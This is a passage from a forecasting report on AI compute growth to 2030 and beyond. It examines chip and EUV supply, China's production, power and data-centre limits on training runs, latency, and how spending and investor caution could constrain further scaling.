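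On the human-only path, people have to find those designs. Dean expected AI-run chip design to raise the average performance of a given area of silicon to 2.4 times the H100's in 2027, rather than the 2.2 times implied by the old trend. Without that help, the 2027 figure is only about 8% lower, but the difference could grow in the 2030s.

### Watts and operations

Dean's near-term forecast has held up well. He expected the world to make 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI now puts Nvidia's output alone at about 23 million, and Broadcom shipped another 2 million as Google TPUs in the third quarter. Dean forecast a total stock of 100 million by the end of 2027, ten times the stock in March 2025. After that, he expected a wafer shortage to slow growth in chip production from 1.65 times a year to around 1.25. With the performance of each chip improving 1.35 times a year, output in H100-equivalents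 would then grow about 1.7 times a year.

Forecasts for 2030 have since fallen. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, attributes to the AI Futures Project a 2025 estimate of 435 gigawatts (GW) of AI compute by 2030. That estimate was hard to reconcile with Dean's wafer limit, since it is seven times the 62 GW he expected at the end of 2027. *Compute Forecast* instead projects about 370 GW by 2031, up from around 30 GW at the start of 2026, and says this agrees with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. It says compute growth has slowed from 3.4 times a year historically to 2.2 now and will fall to 1.25 by 2031, mainly because EUV machines are scarce.

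Europe 2031 does not say which unit its growth rates use, but the future ones fit growth in watts rather than computing power. If annual growth declines smoothly from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, it averages about 1.66-fold, which gives a 12.5-fold increase over five years. That is close to the 12.3-fold increase from 30 to 370 GW. New chips do more operations per watt than old ones, so computing power grows faster than these rates.

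OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in watts, which allows an estimate of how much faster computing capacity grows than power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives OpenAI 0.2 GW and 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and 1.9 GW and 1.7 million H100-equivalents two years later. The power behind each H100-equivalent fell from about 1.9 kilowatts to 1.1, so operations per watt rose about 1.3 times a year. For earlier years, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months while their power needs doubled every year, which implies a gain of nearly 1.3 times a year.

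Multiplying by 1.3 raises Europe 2031's current growth rate from 2.2 to about 2.9 and its projected rate from 1.25 to about 1.6. The current rate is then a little above the 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity that Epoch AI measured over the past year. Total growth to 2031 becomes roughly 45-fold in operations, compared with nearly 100-fold if growth stayed at 2.5-fold a year for five years. The starting level of 30 GW is less convincing than the growth rates. It works out to 2 kilowatts for each of 15 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice OpenAI's figure, so it may include data centres that were not yet full.

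Operations are also an imperfect unit. When Epoch AI counted memory and the links between chips too, it found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, faster than operations alone. The memory shortage could reverse this, so that operations grow faster than the chips' usefulness for work that needs a lot of memory. Nvidia first planned about a terabyte of memory for Rubin Ultra, a chip now expected in 2028, but is reportedly considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes.

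Europe 2031 also assumes, building on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel, that the world will have around 700 EUV machines by 2031. This is plausible, since if ASML reaches 110 a year in 2028 and then stays there, it will deliver about 480 between 2026 and 2030, on top of those already in use. If the machines made only AI chips, they could supply 780 to 870 GW from 2026 onwards, so reaching the projected 370 GW would take somewhat under half of all EUV capacity over the period. The projection therefore already includes most of the one-time gain from AI's rising share of that capacity, leaving little of it for the 2030s.

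### China's separate supply

US export controls keep EUV machines out of China, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese versions are unlikely before 2030. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older machines, which limit it to roughly the 5-nanometre class until at least the end of the decade, with about half the transistor density of TSMC's best process at any given time.

A Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to an Epoch AI report of 6 November 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks the site's growth using satellite images of buildings and cooling equipment. The site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August, running on 170 megawatts, and Epoch AI expects 104,000 by late December. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in August, almost double OpenAI's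 average, so measuring compute in watts overstates China's share. According to Europe 2031, China has about 11.5% of the world's AI compute in watts but only around 5% in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's study of customs records gives China a higher share, about 10% of all AI compute since 2022, including chips made there.

China is further behind in chip production than in installed stock. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Most of these chips depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, or on a slower type of memory. Only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make the equivalent of around a million H100s in 2028, when Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make the equivalent of nearly 100 million.

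China is expanding memory production quickly. In an optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI estimates that if China made 2 million memory wafers a month and used 30% of them for HBM, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That is still less than Nvidia's output in 2026. Chinese factories will therefore add little to world supply before 2030. They could matter more later, because if China built its own EUV machines, its chip production would not be limited by ASML's output, as other countries' production is.

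### Growth in the 2030s

Growth in the number of EUV machines in use gives a rough estimate of how fast leading-edge capacity could grow in the 2030s. Suppose the decade starts with 700 machines in use and ASML making 110 a year. If output stays at 110, the number in use grows by 16% in the first year but by only about 10% a year on average over ten years, because 110 machines is a shrinking share of the total. If ASML increases its output by 10% a year, the number in use grows by about 14% a year. If it sustains its present 30% output growth for the whole decade, the number in use grows by about 25% a year. Upgrades to existing machines would add a little to capacity in each case.

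The table combines these rates with assumptions about AI's share and better chips. Each figure is a yearly multiplier, and the bottom row is the product of the three rows above it. The column for 2025 to 2030 uses Dean's 1.25 for new capacity and assumes AI's share rises from 12% to 50%.

| Source of growth | 2025–2030 | 2030s, low | 2030s, middle | 2030s, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More leading-edge capacity | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
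| AI's rising share of it | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| More computing power per area of silicon | 1.35 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.35 |
| Computing power of new AI chips | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The result for the rest of this decade is close to other estimates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* also puts the recent pace at 2.5 times a year, and Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia's output implies growth of about 2.1 times a year between 2026 and 2028. The middle case for the 2030s is close to the 1.6 times a year converted from Europe 2031's figure, but these two estimates are only partly independent because both assume about 700 EUV machines.

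Over ten years, the low, middle and high rates would multiply the yearly output of AI computing power by about 14, 58 and 360. If output grew 2.5 times a year, it would increase more than 9,000-fold. Even the low case is a large expansion, but it falls far short of the trend behind today's models. One developer's computing power could grow faster than the total for a while if it bought a larger share of the world's chips, but that share can only rise so far.

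ASML has the most influence over which case comes true. It began building a second campus in September 2026, which makes the low case less likely, since it would hardly need one if it expected to keep making 110 machines a year. In the high case, ASML would have to sustain for a decade an expansion it has so far planned for only two years. By 2040 it would be making about 1,500 machines a year, and its suppliers would have to grow as fast. AI systems could make this easier by helping to build and run factories. Chinese EUV machines could also raise the total number of chips. So could new manufacturers such as Terafab, the plant Elon Musk plans in Texas, but only if ASML can supply them without sending fewer machines to other chipmakers.

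Growth could fall below 1.3 if a war or blockade cut off Taiwan, where TSMC is putting most of its new plants, or if investors stopped paying for chips. Delays in the supply chain would prolong the effects of a slump. If chipmakers cancelled machine orders in 2028 and placed them again a year later, the missing machines would still limit wafer supply in 2031.

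## How large a training run could power and data centres support?

By 2030 one developer could probably power a training run of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP, at least 100 times the size of the largest known run. A developer that got less power than it wanted would probably reach a given size about a year late. Over the longer term, power is more likely to limit the total amount of AI computing than the size of a single run.

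### What one run needs

Thousands of chips work in step during a training run. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its share of a batch of data. The groups then combine their results, adjust the model's internal numbers and start on the next batch. A slow group holds up all the others, so developers usually put the chips close together and join them with very fast links. The site has to power all the chips at once for months.

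An H100 chip draws 700 watts, but servers, networking and cooling raise the total to about 1,700 watts per chip. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a frontier model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI, the run needed 27 megawatts (MW) for 72 days. The largest known run is still xAI's for Grok 4, from 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI used at least 100,000 H100s at a site with a capacity of around 150 MW.

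The size of a training run is the combined peak speed of its chips, times the share of that speed they achieve (usually 30 to 40%), times the length of the run. For example, Epoch AI puts SpaceX's Colossus 2 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, each with a peak of 2 × 10^15 operations a second. At 30% of that speed, the site could do nearly 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

Many recent frontier runs have lasted close to 100 days. Longer runs need less power for the same total compute, but only up to a point. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by EPRI (the electricity industry's research institute) and Epoch AI, puts the limit on run length at 14 to 15 months. Chips and methods improve so fast that a run longer than that would achieve less than one that started later and finished at the same time.

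### Epoch AI's estimate from 2024

In August 2024 Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study of whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. The researchers considered four limits and estimated the largest run each would allow in 2030. They gave every input a range and combined the ranges in a simulation.

| Limit | Expected supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
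|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power at linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments or their equivalent) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency (unavoidable delays in the calculation) | does not apply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

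The power estimate starts from the roughly 40 GW of capacity that US data centres had in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring it to about 90 GW in 2030, and ordinary internet and cloud services would need 60 GW of that. The largest company might hold a third of the remaining 30 GW and devote 80% of its share, or about 8 GW, to one run.

Epoch AI then compared this with the power needed for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 5,000 times as large as the one for Llama 3.1. It expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch to less precise 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW. It concluded that such a run would probably be feasible, and that power was the tightest limit, followed by chips.

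The assumptions about power supply now look cautious. Like Europe 2031, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the world's AI capacity at about 30 GW around the start of 2026. The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Even a half share would be 15 GW, already half of what the 2024 study expected in 2030. (The baseline is uncertain, since EPRI put US capacity at only 5 GW in August 2025.)

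Single sites are also on course to reach gigawatt scale. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at just over 1 GW in November. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028. Chip supply should not prevent a single run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP either, because it would take about 20 million H100-equivalents, only a third more than the world's stock at the start of 2026.

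The assumption that a run would last 216 days, three times as long as Llama 3.1's 72, has held up less well. EPRI expects runs of about 200 days in 2030 only if they keep getting longer by 15% a year. If runs stay at 100 days, the same amount of training would need 13 GW instead of 6 GW.

### Forecasts of demand

EPRI projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. It starts from around 100 MW in early 2025 and assumes that training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, hardware efficiency improves by 33 to 52% a year, and runs get 10 to 20% longer each year. Dividing 4.2 by the middle values for efficiency and run length, 1.42 and 1.15, gives growth in power of about 2.6-fold a year.

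This is a forecast of demand. EPRI did not model supply, and it doubts that 10 GW runs will be feasible by 2030. Known runs are also smaller than projected. The projection implies that the largest should have drawn about 300 to 500 MW by August 2026, but Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* still put the record at just over 100 MW. Developers may have done larger runs without disclosing them.

Forecasts for data centres as a whole have risen. The 2024 study cited a projection of 400 terawatt-hours (TWh) for US data centres in 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) now expects 649 TWh, or 74 GW on average. That would be 11.8% of US electricity, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3%. China may use even more, despite having far fewer AI chips. China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple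 by 2030* (2026) reports an industry forecast of 774 TWh.

BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) forecasts that data centres worldwide will use 2,354 TWh in 2035, almost four times today's level. That is an average of 269 GW for AI and all other uses, which is hard to reconcile with Europe 2031's projection, based on chip supply, of 370 GW for AI alone by 2031. If demand grows steadily, BloombergNEF's forecast implies an average of only about 150 GW in 2031. Data centres typically use about half their rated capacity, so this corresponds to roughly 300 GW of capacity for all purposes. Either energy forecasts are still too low, as they have been before, or some of the projected chips will have no power.

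### Where the power could come from

Developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less, according to Epoch AI (2025), but connecting it to the grid often takes longer. In the United States, connection requests for 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process. New transmission lines take about ten years, and transformers can take two. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the country has enough electricity and that the problem is delivering it.

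Data centres could get a connection sooner by using less power when the grid is busiest. Norris and colleagues (2025), whose analysis Epoch AI cites, found that the existing US grid could serve another 76 GW of data centres if they cut their use for about 22 hours a year. A training run could slow down during those hours or draw on batteries, though a 1 GW site would need 4 gigawatt-hours of storage to get through a four-hour peak.

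Gas plants take less than two years to build, but turbines now take longer than that to arrive. In July 2026 GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy had nearly 70 GW on order and lead times of three years or more (Penrod 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). These orders come from many industries, so data centres will get only some of them. The three big makers are expanding production, and Italy's Ansaldo is re-entering the US market (Patel 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Siemens Energy thinks high demand could last until 2035 (Penrod 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

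On-site generation avoids the wait for a grid connection. xAI and Meta have started up large sites using hundreds of megawatts of their own power. No AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of in October 2025 was planned to have more than 1 GW of off-grid generation, because a larger gas supply needs a major pipeline. Most companies treat on-site generation as a stopgap until their grid connection is ready.

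Local opposition can stop a project that has equipment and money. The Carnegie Endowment lists local opposition, grid capacity and permits as tightening constraints in the United States. *US data center electricity use could more than double by 2030* (Walton, 2026) covers a Kansas Health Institute report that describes a conflict between states, which want the investment, and nearby communities, which worry about health and the environment. Opposition matters less for a single run than for the whole industry, because a developer needs only a few places that will accept a large site, or could use many smaller sites instead.

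### Spreading a run over several sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, from October 2025, describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site is near a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of optical fibre connects the sites in a ring. Each site processes its share of a batch of training data, and then the sites exchange their corrections to the model.

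A signal takes about 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring. Exchanging the corrections for a model with 72 trillion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) takes about 220 milliseconds, including that travel time. Each batch takes 4.8 seconds to process, so the run would last less than 5% longer even if every chip sat idle during the exchange. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with roughly $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

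With 2025 chips, this run would reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. If operations per watt keep improving 1.3-fold a year, the same 10 GW would support a run of nearly 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, close to the 2024 study's result.

Google has already trained Gemini models across several metropolitan areas, and Nvidia has trained a smaller model across two sites 1,000 km apart, so the human-only path needs no breakthrough in multi-site training. Microsoft, Google and others are building connected gigawatt-scale sites, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Developers still prefer a single large site when they can get one, because long links can fail and need permits in many places. Epoch AI expects them to split runs across sites mainly above 10 GW.

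### A limit or a delay?

Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. But the price of generating power is unlikely to stop anyone. The 2024 study estimated that H100s cost about $17,000 for each kilowatt they use, while a gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt. Turbine prices have since risen by 50% (Ehsan, 2026, *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*). Even if the whole plant cost 50% more, it would cost less than a tenth as much as the chips. Epoch AI expected power, including fuel, to cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, which is a large expense but better than leaving the chips idle.

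The delay to a single run should be short. Suppose a developer gets only 4 GW in 2030, the bottom of EPRI's range, and trains for 100 days. By the 2024 study's arithmetic, the run would use about 6 × 10^28 FLOP. If training compute is growing fourfold a year, the developer would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP less than a year later.

Total AI computing is harder to power. If AI used 370 GW in 2031 and grew by 25% a year, utilities and developers would have to add over 90 GW in the next year. The United States added 25 GW of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010. Other countries and other kinds of power would help, but computing could still grow more slowly than chip factories allow. Orders for turbines and transmission lines would eventually catch up, so even this shortage would be temporary, though it could last for much of the 2030s.

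### The latency wall

Even with unlimited power and chips, a training run could not be arbitrarily large, because the model has to finish learning from one batch of data before it starts the next. Each batch passes through the model's layers in order, forwards to make a prediction and then backwards to work out the corrections. Epoch AI's 2024 study counts eight matrix multiplications per layer for the two passes. Each multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds on common hardware, so each layer takes at least about 110 microseconds per batch, and adding chips does not shorten this.

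A model with 850 layers that each take 120 microseconds would need at least a tenth of a second per step, so about 230 million steps would fit into nine months. At 60 million tokens a step, reportedly GPT-4's batch size, the model would train on 1.4 × 10^16 tokens. A common rule for using compute efficiently is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 700 trillion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the largest possible run is about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Communication between servers can raise the time per layer to 400 microseconds, which lowers the limit to about 7 × 10^30.

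Larger batches reduce the number of steps a training run needs. Each batch gives an estimate of how to adjust the model, and like an opinion poll, the estimate gets more accurate as the sample grows. Beyond the critical batch size, though, adding more data to each step helps little.

The critical batch size may be much larger than the 2024 study assumed. Bergsma and colleagues (2025), whose work Epoch AI used for its 23-site example, found that it grows roughly with the square root of the dataset size. That implies batches of nearly 3 billion tokens for the run above. The unavoidable delays would then total only about three weeks, even at 400 microseconds per layer. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the runs the rule was based on, but the limit that delays place on run size is probably higher than it looked in 2024.

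If the largest run reached 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 and then grew with chip output in the middle case, 58-fold in ten years, it would be about 10^31 FLOP in 2040. Latency would therefore matter in the late 2030s only if the older estimate of batch size is right. Reinforcement learning partly eases the problem because a model can make many attempts at once, but it also adds a delay, since a model practising on a day-long task has to finish before it gets a reward.

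### The runs developers choose

Colossus 2 could do a training run more than ten times the size of Grok 4's in 100 days, but nobody has disclosed a run that large. Developers had spare capacity a year earlier too. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do about 70 GPT-4-sized runs in the time GPT-4 took to train, a total of about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Yet according to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP.

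Developers have other uses for the chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each took about a third of AI's power. A large run also occupies its chips for months, and if it produces a larger model, each answer takes more computation. EPRI notes that Amazon could use its 2 GW site for smaller models or for customers if a single huge run proved unnecessary.

In 2025 a frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing, according to Epoch AI. The 2024 study estimated that one developer could devote about 26% to a single run. Raising the share from 2.5% to 26% would make the largest run about ten times as big without any new chips, but a developer can do this only once. The developer would also have to expect the better model to earn more than those chips could earn from customers in the meantime.

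## Who would pay, and for how long?

Buyers can probably afford to double their purchases of AI computing every year until around 2030. After that, spending cannot grow much faster than the world economy, so most further growth in computing will have to come from lower prices. Funding could run short sooner if investors lose confidence, as some did in autumn 2026.

### Spending and revenue

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spend the most on AI data centres. In the third quarter of 2026 their combined capital spending, most of it on data centres and the machines inside them, passed $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) totals their plans for the whole year at $720 to $740 billion, up from just over $640 billion in January. He thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down.

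Some of this money does not go to AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's $220 billion for 2026 also covers robots and satellites. But the total leaves out other buyers, such as SpaceX and the Chinese companies. *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites an estimate of nearly $800 billion, which also counts finance leases and customers' prepayments. These errors partly cancel out, so $730 billion is a reasonable figure for the world's AI capital spending in 2026.

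Developers earn much less than this, but their revenue is growing faster. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the company filing covered in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A company's run rate is its recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026.

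Growth has since slowed. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The combined $131 billion is 25% more than in August, a growth rate of about 2.4-fold a year. Anthropic also warns in its filing that its growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026).

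Customers eventually have to pay for the equipment. Google told investors that about 65% of its infrastructure spending goes on servers and networking equipment, which last about six years, and the rest on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. If the other buyers spend in the same proportions and a data centre lasts 20 years, the $730 billion spent in 2026 adds about $90 billion a year in depreciation. That excludes electricity, staff and profit, and each later year of spending adds more depreciation. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would cover the depreciation from one such year of spending but not from two. The big buyers also earn money from the same equipment through search, advertising and other cloud customers, so those two companies' revenue doesn't have to cover all of it.

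### Where the money comes from

The big four used to pay for nearly everything from their own profits, but their spending is now close to the most those profits can cover. Fitzgerald puts their combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) at $62 billion for the twelve months to September, 70% less than a year earlier. Over the same period, Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash, but its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, mainly because of AI spending, according to Amazon (2026).

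Companies that spend more than they earn have to borrow or sell shares. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did both in the third quarter. Its capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow, leaving it about $9 billion short, and it sold $28.7 billion in debt notes and $12.4 billion in stock. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that it will need another $63 to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year.

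Companies without such large profits can borrow against their chips. If the borrower stops paying, the lender takes the chips and rents them out or sells them. The risk is that chips lose value quickly. Todd notes that the price of computing has historically fallen by about 30% a year, so a chip that earns $100 in its first year would earn $34 in its fourth. A lender therefore wants its money back within a few years. In early 2026 the price instead rose by 30% in four months because computing was scarce. Loans made at such prices look safe, but they could go bad if supply catches up.

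A company can also get others to pay for construction. Meta has agreed to put up only 20% of the money for two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion in total. It will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029. This postpones most of Meta's spending, but the company would owe the rent even if demand were lower than expected.

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) closed on 20 November with the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion. A private sale alongside it brought the total to $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). SpaceX had raised $85.7 billion in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). On its own, Anthropic's $119.5 billion would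 pay for about three years of compute at its third-quarter rate of nearly $10 billion a quarter, or about 14 months if its compute spending keeps growing fourfold a year.

Anthropic has committed to spend far more than it has raised. It has signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. That averages over $100 billion a year, more than its present revenue. About $121 billion of the total is for Google's cloud, and Google has $924 billion of purchase commitments itself. The two companies' finances are less independent than they look, because if Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, Google could be left with data centres and no customer able to pay for them.

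### The fall in AI shares

By October investors had begun to doubt that the spending would pay off. On 22 October the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, had its steepest one-day fall since June. A week later Alphabet lost almost 13% of its market value, or $500 billion, on its worst trading day ever. Alphabet's cloud revenue had more than doubled, but its total revenue and earnings were lower than analysts expected (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon's shares fell by about 7% on the same evening, while Microsoft's had risen by about 4% a day earlier after good results.

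Investors worried about cash as well as growth. D'Innocenzio reports that they feared Amazon was spending too much cash on AI, and that the rush to build data centres had caused worries across the industry.

The fall made capital more expensive but did not cut it off. Anthropic priced its shares above its proposed range on 18 November, about three weeks after Alphabet's fall. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, down from the $2 trillion investors had once expected, so it had to sell a stake one-third larger to raise the same amount. OpenAI has cut its target valuation to $1.25 trillion.

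The big buyers' October forecasts also showed no plans to pull back. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and the companies that gave early guidance for 2027 expected to spend significantly more. They issued these forecasts with their results, before seeing how investors would react, so the next round will be a better test of their willingness to keep spending.

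### A ceiling set by the world economy

Spending that grows much faster than the economy eventually has to slow, because it cannot exceed everything the economy produces. Suppose world output is $120 trillion in 2026 and grows by 5% a year, including inflation. AI spending of $730 billion is then 0.6% of output. If spending grows by 40% a year, its share of output grows by about a third each year (1.40/1.05 ≈ 1.33), reaching 1.1% after two years, 3.4% after six and 10.8% after ten.

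The table shows the year in which spending would pass each share of world output. The top rate is the big four's spending growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and the middle rate is slightly higher than they would need to spend $1 trillion in 2027.

| Yearly growth in spending | Passes 1% | Passes 3% | Passes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 |
| 40% | 2028 | 2032 | 2036 |
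| 20% | 2030 | 2038 | 2047 |

AI spending would reach 1% of world output if companies spent only a little more than they already plan. At 3%, it would be about $5.5 trillion in 2032, and customers would have to pay trillions of dollars a year for AI services. A 10% share is hard to imagine without a transformed economy, because the world invests roughly a quarter of its output and AI would take two-fifths of that. Economy-wide automation could raise output fast enough to make more spending possible, but without it AI spending cannot keep growing at its present rate beyond the early 2030s.

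Computing can grow faster than spending because it gets cheaper. If its price falls by 30% a year, increasing spending by 40% a year doubles the amount of computing bought each year. This is close to the 2.2-fold annual growth that chip factories could probably supply until 2030. Keeping up today's 2.5-fold growth would require spending to rise by 75% a year, and spending would then pass 10% of world output in 2032.

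Money should be less of a problem in the 2030s if chip factories can increase output only 1.5-fold a year, the middle case for that decade. If prices fell by 30% a year, spending would need to grow by only 5% a year to buy all those chips, no faster than the economy. If prices fell only as fast as designers got more computing power out of each piece of silicon, spending would have to grow by about 15% a year, rising from about 2% of world output in 2030 to 5% in 2040. That is a large share, but reaching it would not require spending to grow as fast as it has in recent years.

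### Why investors move in steps

Investors may stop well short of this ceiling because they want to see results before committing more money, as Edelman and Ho argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. Expanding computing a thousandfold would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows how much revenue it would bring in. It is safer to expand tenfold, release the resulting models and see what customers pay before deciding on the next step. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

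The wait between steps also gets longer as investments grow. A developer can rent chips for up to $30 million almost at once, while buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. Building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. A very large data centre or a power plant, at $10 to $30 billion, takes two to three years. An investment of around $300 billion would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the lead time, the gap between planning a project and releasing the model it makes possible.

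OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, and that figure was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expect longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

A rough calculation shows how an extra year of lead time per tenfold increase can add up to a five-year delay. Six doublings turn $15 billion into nearly $1 trillion. At 2.2-fold annual growth, a doubling takes about 0.9 years, so all six would take a little over five years. But a doubling is about three-tenths of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so each one adds roughly 0.3 years to the lead time. If the first takes 0.9 years, the second takes 1.2 and the sixth 2.4, for a total of almost ten years, which gives 2035. If each tenfold increase added only four months, which Edelman and Ho consider possible, the same calculation would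 give 2032.

One reply is that investors don't have to wait for each step to finish if revenue is already growing fast. Todd says more generally that more revenue means more money for compute. Anthropic's contracts support this. The company has $81 billion of yearly revenue and has committed to spending eleven times that, much of it on computers that haven't been built yet. Edelman and Ho also accept that better benchmarks could let investors judge a model's economic value earlier.

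Other evidence from 2026 fits their argument better. In the third quarter Anthropic needed more computing than it had ordered in advance, so it used $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than comparable long-term ones. Its contracts also fall short of the faster schedule. Even if every dollar due by the end of 2030 bought equipment that was still running then, Anthropic would have less than half of a trillion-dollar cluster. It could sign more contracts, but the later it signs them, the less equipment it can have running by 2030.

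Developers can also move computing from serving customers to research. Edelman and Ho thought that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, even if total computing grew more slowly. By their estimate, that period is now ending. Any further shift would also cost more than it did in 2025, because developers now earn much more from customers on the same chips, and that revenue helps pay for the next ones.

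Lead times could also shorten. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when such projects usually take one to two years. Governments could speed up construction too, and companies can apply for permits before they have raised the money. These measures help more with buildings than with chip factories and the machines inside them, which determine how quickly the largest investments can proceed.

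### A forecast that came too early

Predictions that compute growth is about to slow have been wrong before. In 2022 Georgetown's CSET wrote that a slowdown might already have begun. It argued that compute could not keep growing for long at the previous decade's rate because training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and traffic between thousands of processors was hard to manage. It expected researchers to rely more on better algorithms and specialised systems than on more compute.

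CSET was right that growth would slow, but it slowed only a little. CSET calculated that OpenAI's GPT-3, one of the largest models of 2020, had used 600,000 times as much compute as a famous model of 2012, which is growth of about 5.3-fold a year. GPT-3 was trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 in 2025, roughly 1,600 times as much, so growth over those five years was about 4.4-fold a year. During that time, engineers learned to make over 100,000 chips work together on one model.

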